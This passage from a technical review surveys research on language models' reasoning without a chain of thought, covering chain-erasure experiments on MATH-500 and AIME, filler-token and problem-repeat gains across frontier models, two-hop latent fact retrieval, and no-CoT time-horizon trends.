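Open-weight language models did badly on the same problem stated in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object and listed the rotations to apply. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62 per cent of the time for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. Without one, none of the Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) exceeded 3 per cent at any length, even on the two problems whose ceiling is 1. A large model has far more layers than it needs for four rotations, so this failure doesn't look like a limit of depth.

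### Erasing the chain on mathematics benchmarks

He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of four reasoning models on school competition mathematics. Three were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Qwen3-32B. After each model finished its reasoning, the researchers replaced that reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer.

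On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, this reduced the share of correct answers by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving it between 0.13 and 0.33. The largest model had the highest remaining accuracy. On problems from the AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 set and 0.69 on the 2025 set.

Nobody knows the highest score possible on these benchmarks in one pass, so the losses don't show how much of the mathematics requires a chain of thought. They are an upper estimate for these particular models, since a model with better training might solve more of the problems in one pass. For a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, the highest possible score is meaningful only if we limit the size of the circuit, because a big enough circuit could store all the answers.

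With only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 13%, 33% and 60% on the 2024 AIME problems. The answer already appeared in that part of the chain for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. The model seems to have taken the answer from the chain in most cases, and rarely to have completed unfinished reasoning in its final pass.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045, because the sentence with the answer was intact. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer was still readable as a string in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation may be that the models had never seen such scrambled text and couldn't tell which number was the answer.

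### Arithmetic and mathematics without a chain

Larger models can do a fair amount of mathematics in one pass. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer two sets of problems immediately. One set contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the other contained 907 fairly easy competition problems.

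Greenblatt compared three prompts. One stated the problem once, another repeated it (ten times for arithmetic, five times for competition problems), and the third added filler, a count up to 100 or 300. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Model | Arithmetic: once | Repeated | With filler | Competition: once | Repeated | With filler |
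|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 68 | 32 | 47 | 54 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 60 | 59 | 45 | 51 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 60 | 57 | 39 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 16 | 15 | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 19 | 18 |

Pfau and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the oldest model that improved measurably with repeats.

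The gain comes from the filler itself, not the wording of the prompt. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but didn't include any, it solved 45.8 per cent of the competition problems, about the same as the usual 45.2 per cent. With the filler, it solved 51.1 per cent. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting. More filler wasn't always better. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 58.7 per cent with 100 filler numbers to 55.5 per cent with 1,000.

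Repeating the problem or adding filler tokens gives a model more positions but no more layers. If the model solves a problem only with these extra positions, it already had enough layers, and something else limited it. The limit may have been the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Every token in a second copy of the problem can attend to the whole first copy. Or the model may have had too few positions for intermediate results.

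*Reading Between the Dots* examined the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they used filler to look up facts, combine numbers and edit strings. Attention carried information from the question to the filler positions and from there to the answer. Copying the stored keys and values at these positions from one example to another changed the model's answer to match the first example. This is direct evidence that the models compute something useful at the filler positions, even without special training on filler.

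One-pass accuracy still depends on how difficult the problem is. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME qualifier, a strong high-school student. With five repeats, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it rated at three to four minutes. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6 per cent of the whole set, compared with 51 per cent for the best one-pass prompts.

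Memorised answers can distort such measurements. On past AIME problems and the MATH collection, Opus 4.5 was 80 to 90 per cent accurate without a chain of thought, and it did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training, and built the second set from less familiar sources. Memorisation also makes the results of He and colleagues on these benchmarks harder to interpret, because some of the accuracy that remains without a chain of thought may come from remembered answers.

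### Combining facts without a chain

In theory, a transformer needs only two layers to look up one fact and use it to find another. Language models have far more layers, but they often fail at this when they have to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the questions with two steps and 34 per cent of those with three. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, and the newer Opus 4.5 did worse.

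Missing knowledge can't fully explain these failures, since the questions use facts that language models already know. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that the way models learn facts matters. The study trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Both kinds of question require two lookups, so the number of layers can't explain the difference.

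One possible explanation is where the weights store the facts. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, so a model that stores a fact only in its early layers can't look it up in the second step. Facts that occur in many contexts during ordinary training might be available in more layers than facts from brief fine-tuning. In that case depth and training both matter, because the model has enough layers but hasn't learned to use them in the right order.

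Across many kinds of task, language models are improving more slowly in one pass than with a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures one-pass performance by a time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model gets right half of the time. Without a chain, this horizon doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks with a chain found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a pass. Some of the questions test recall of facts, so part of the one-pass improvement may reflect growing knowledge.
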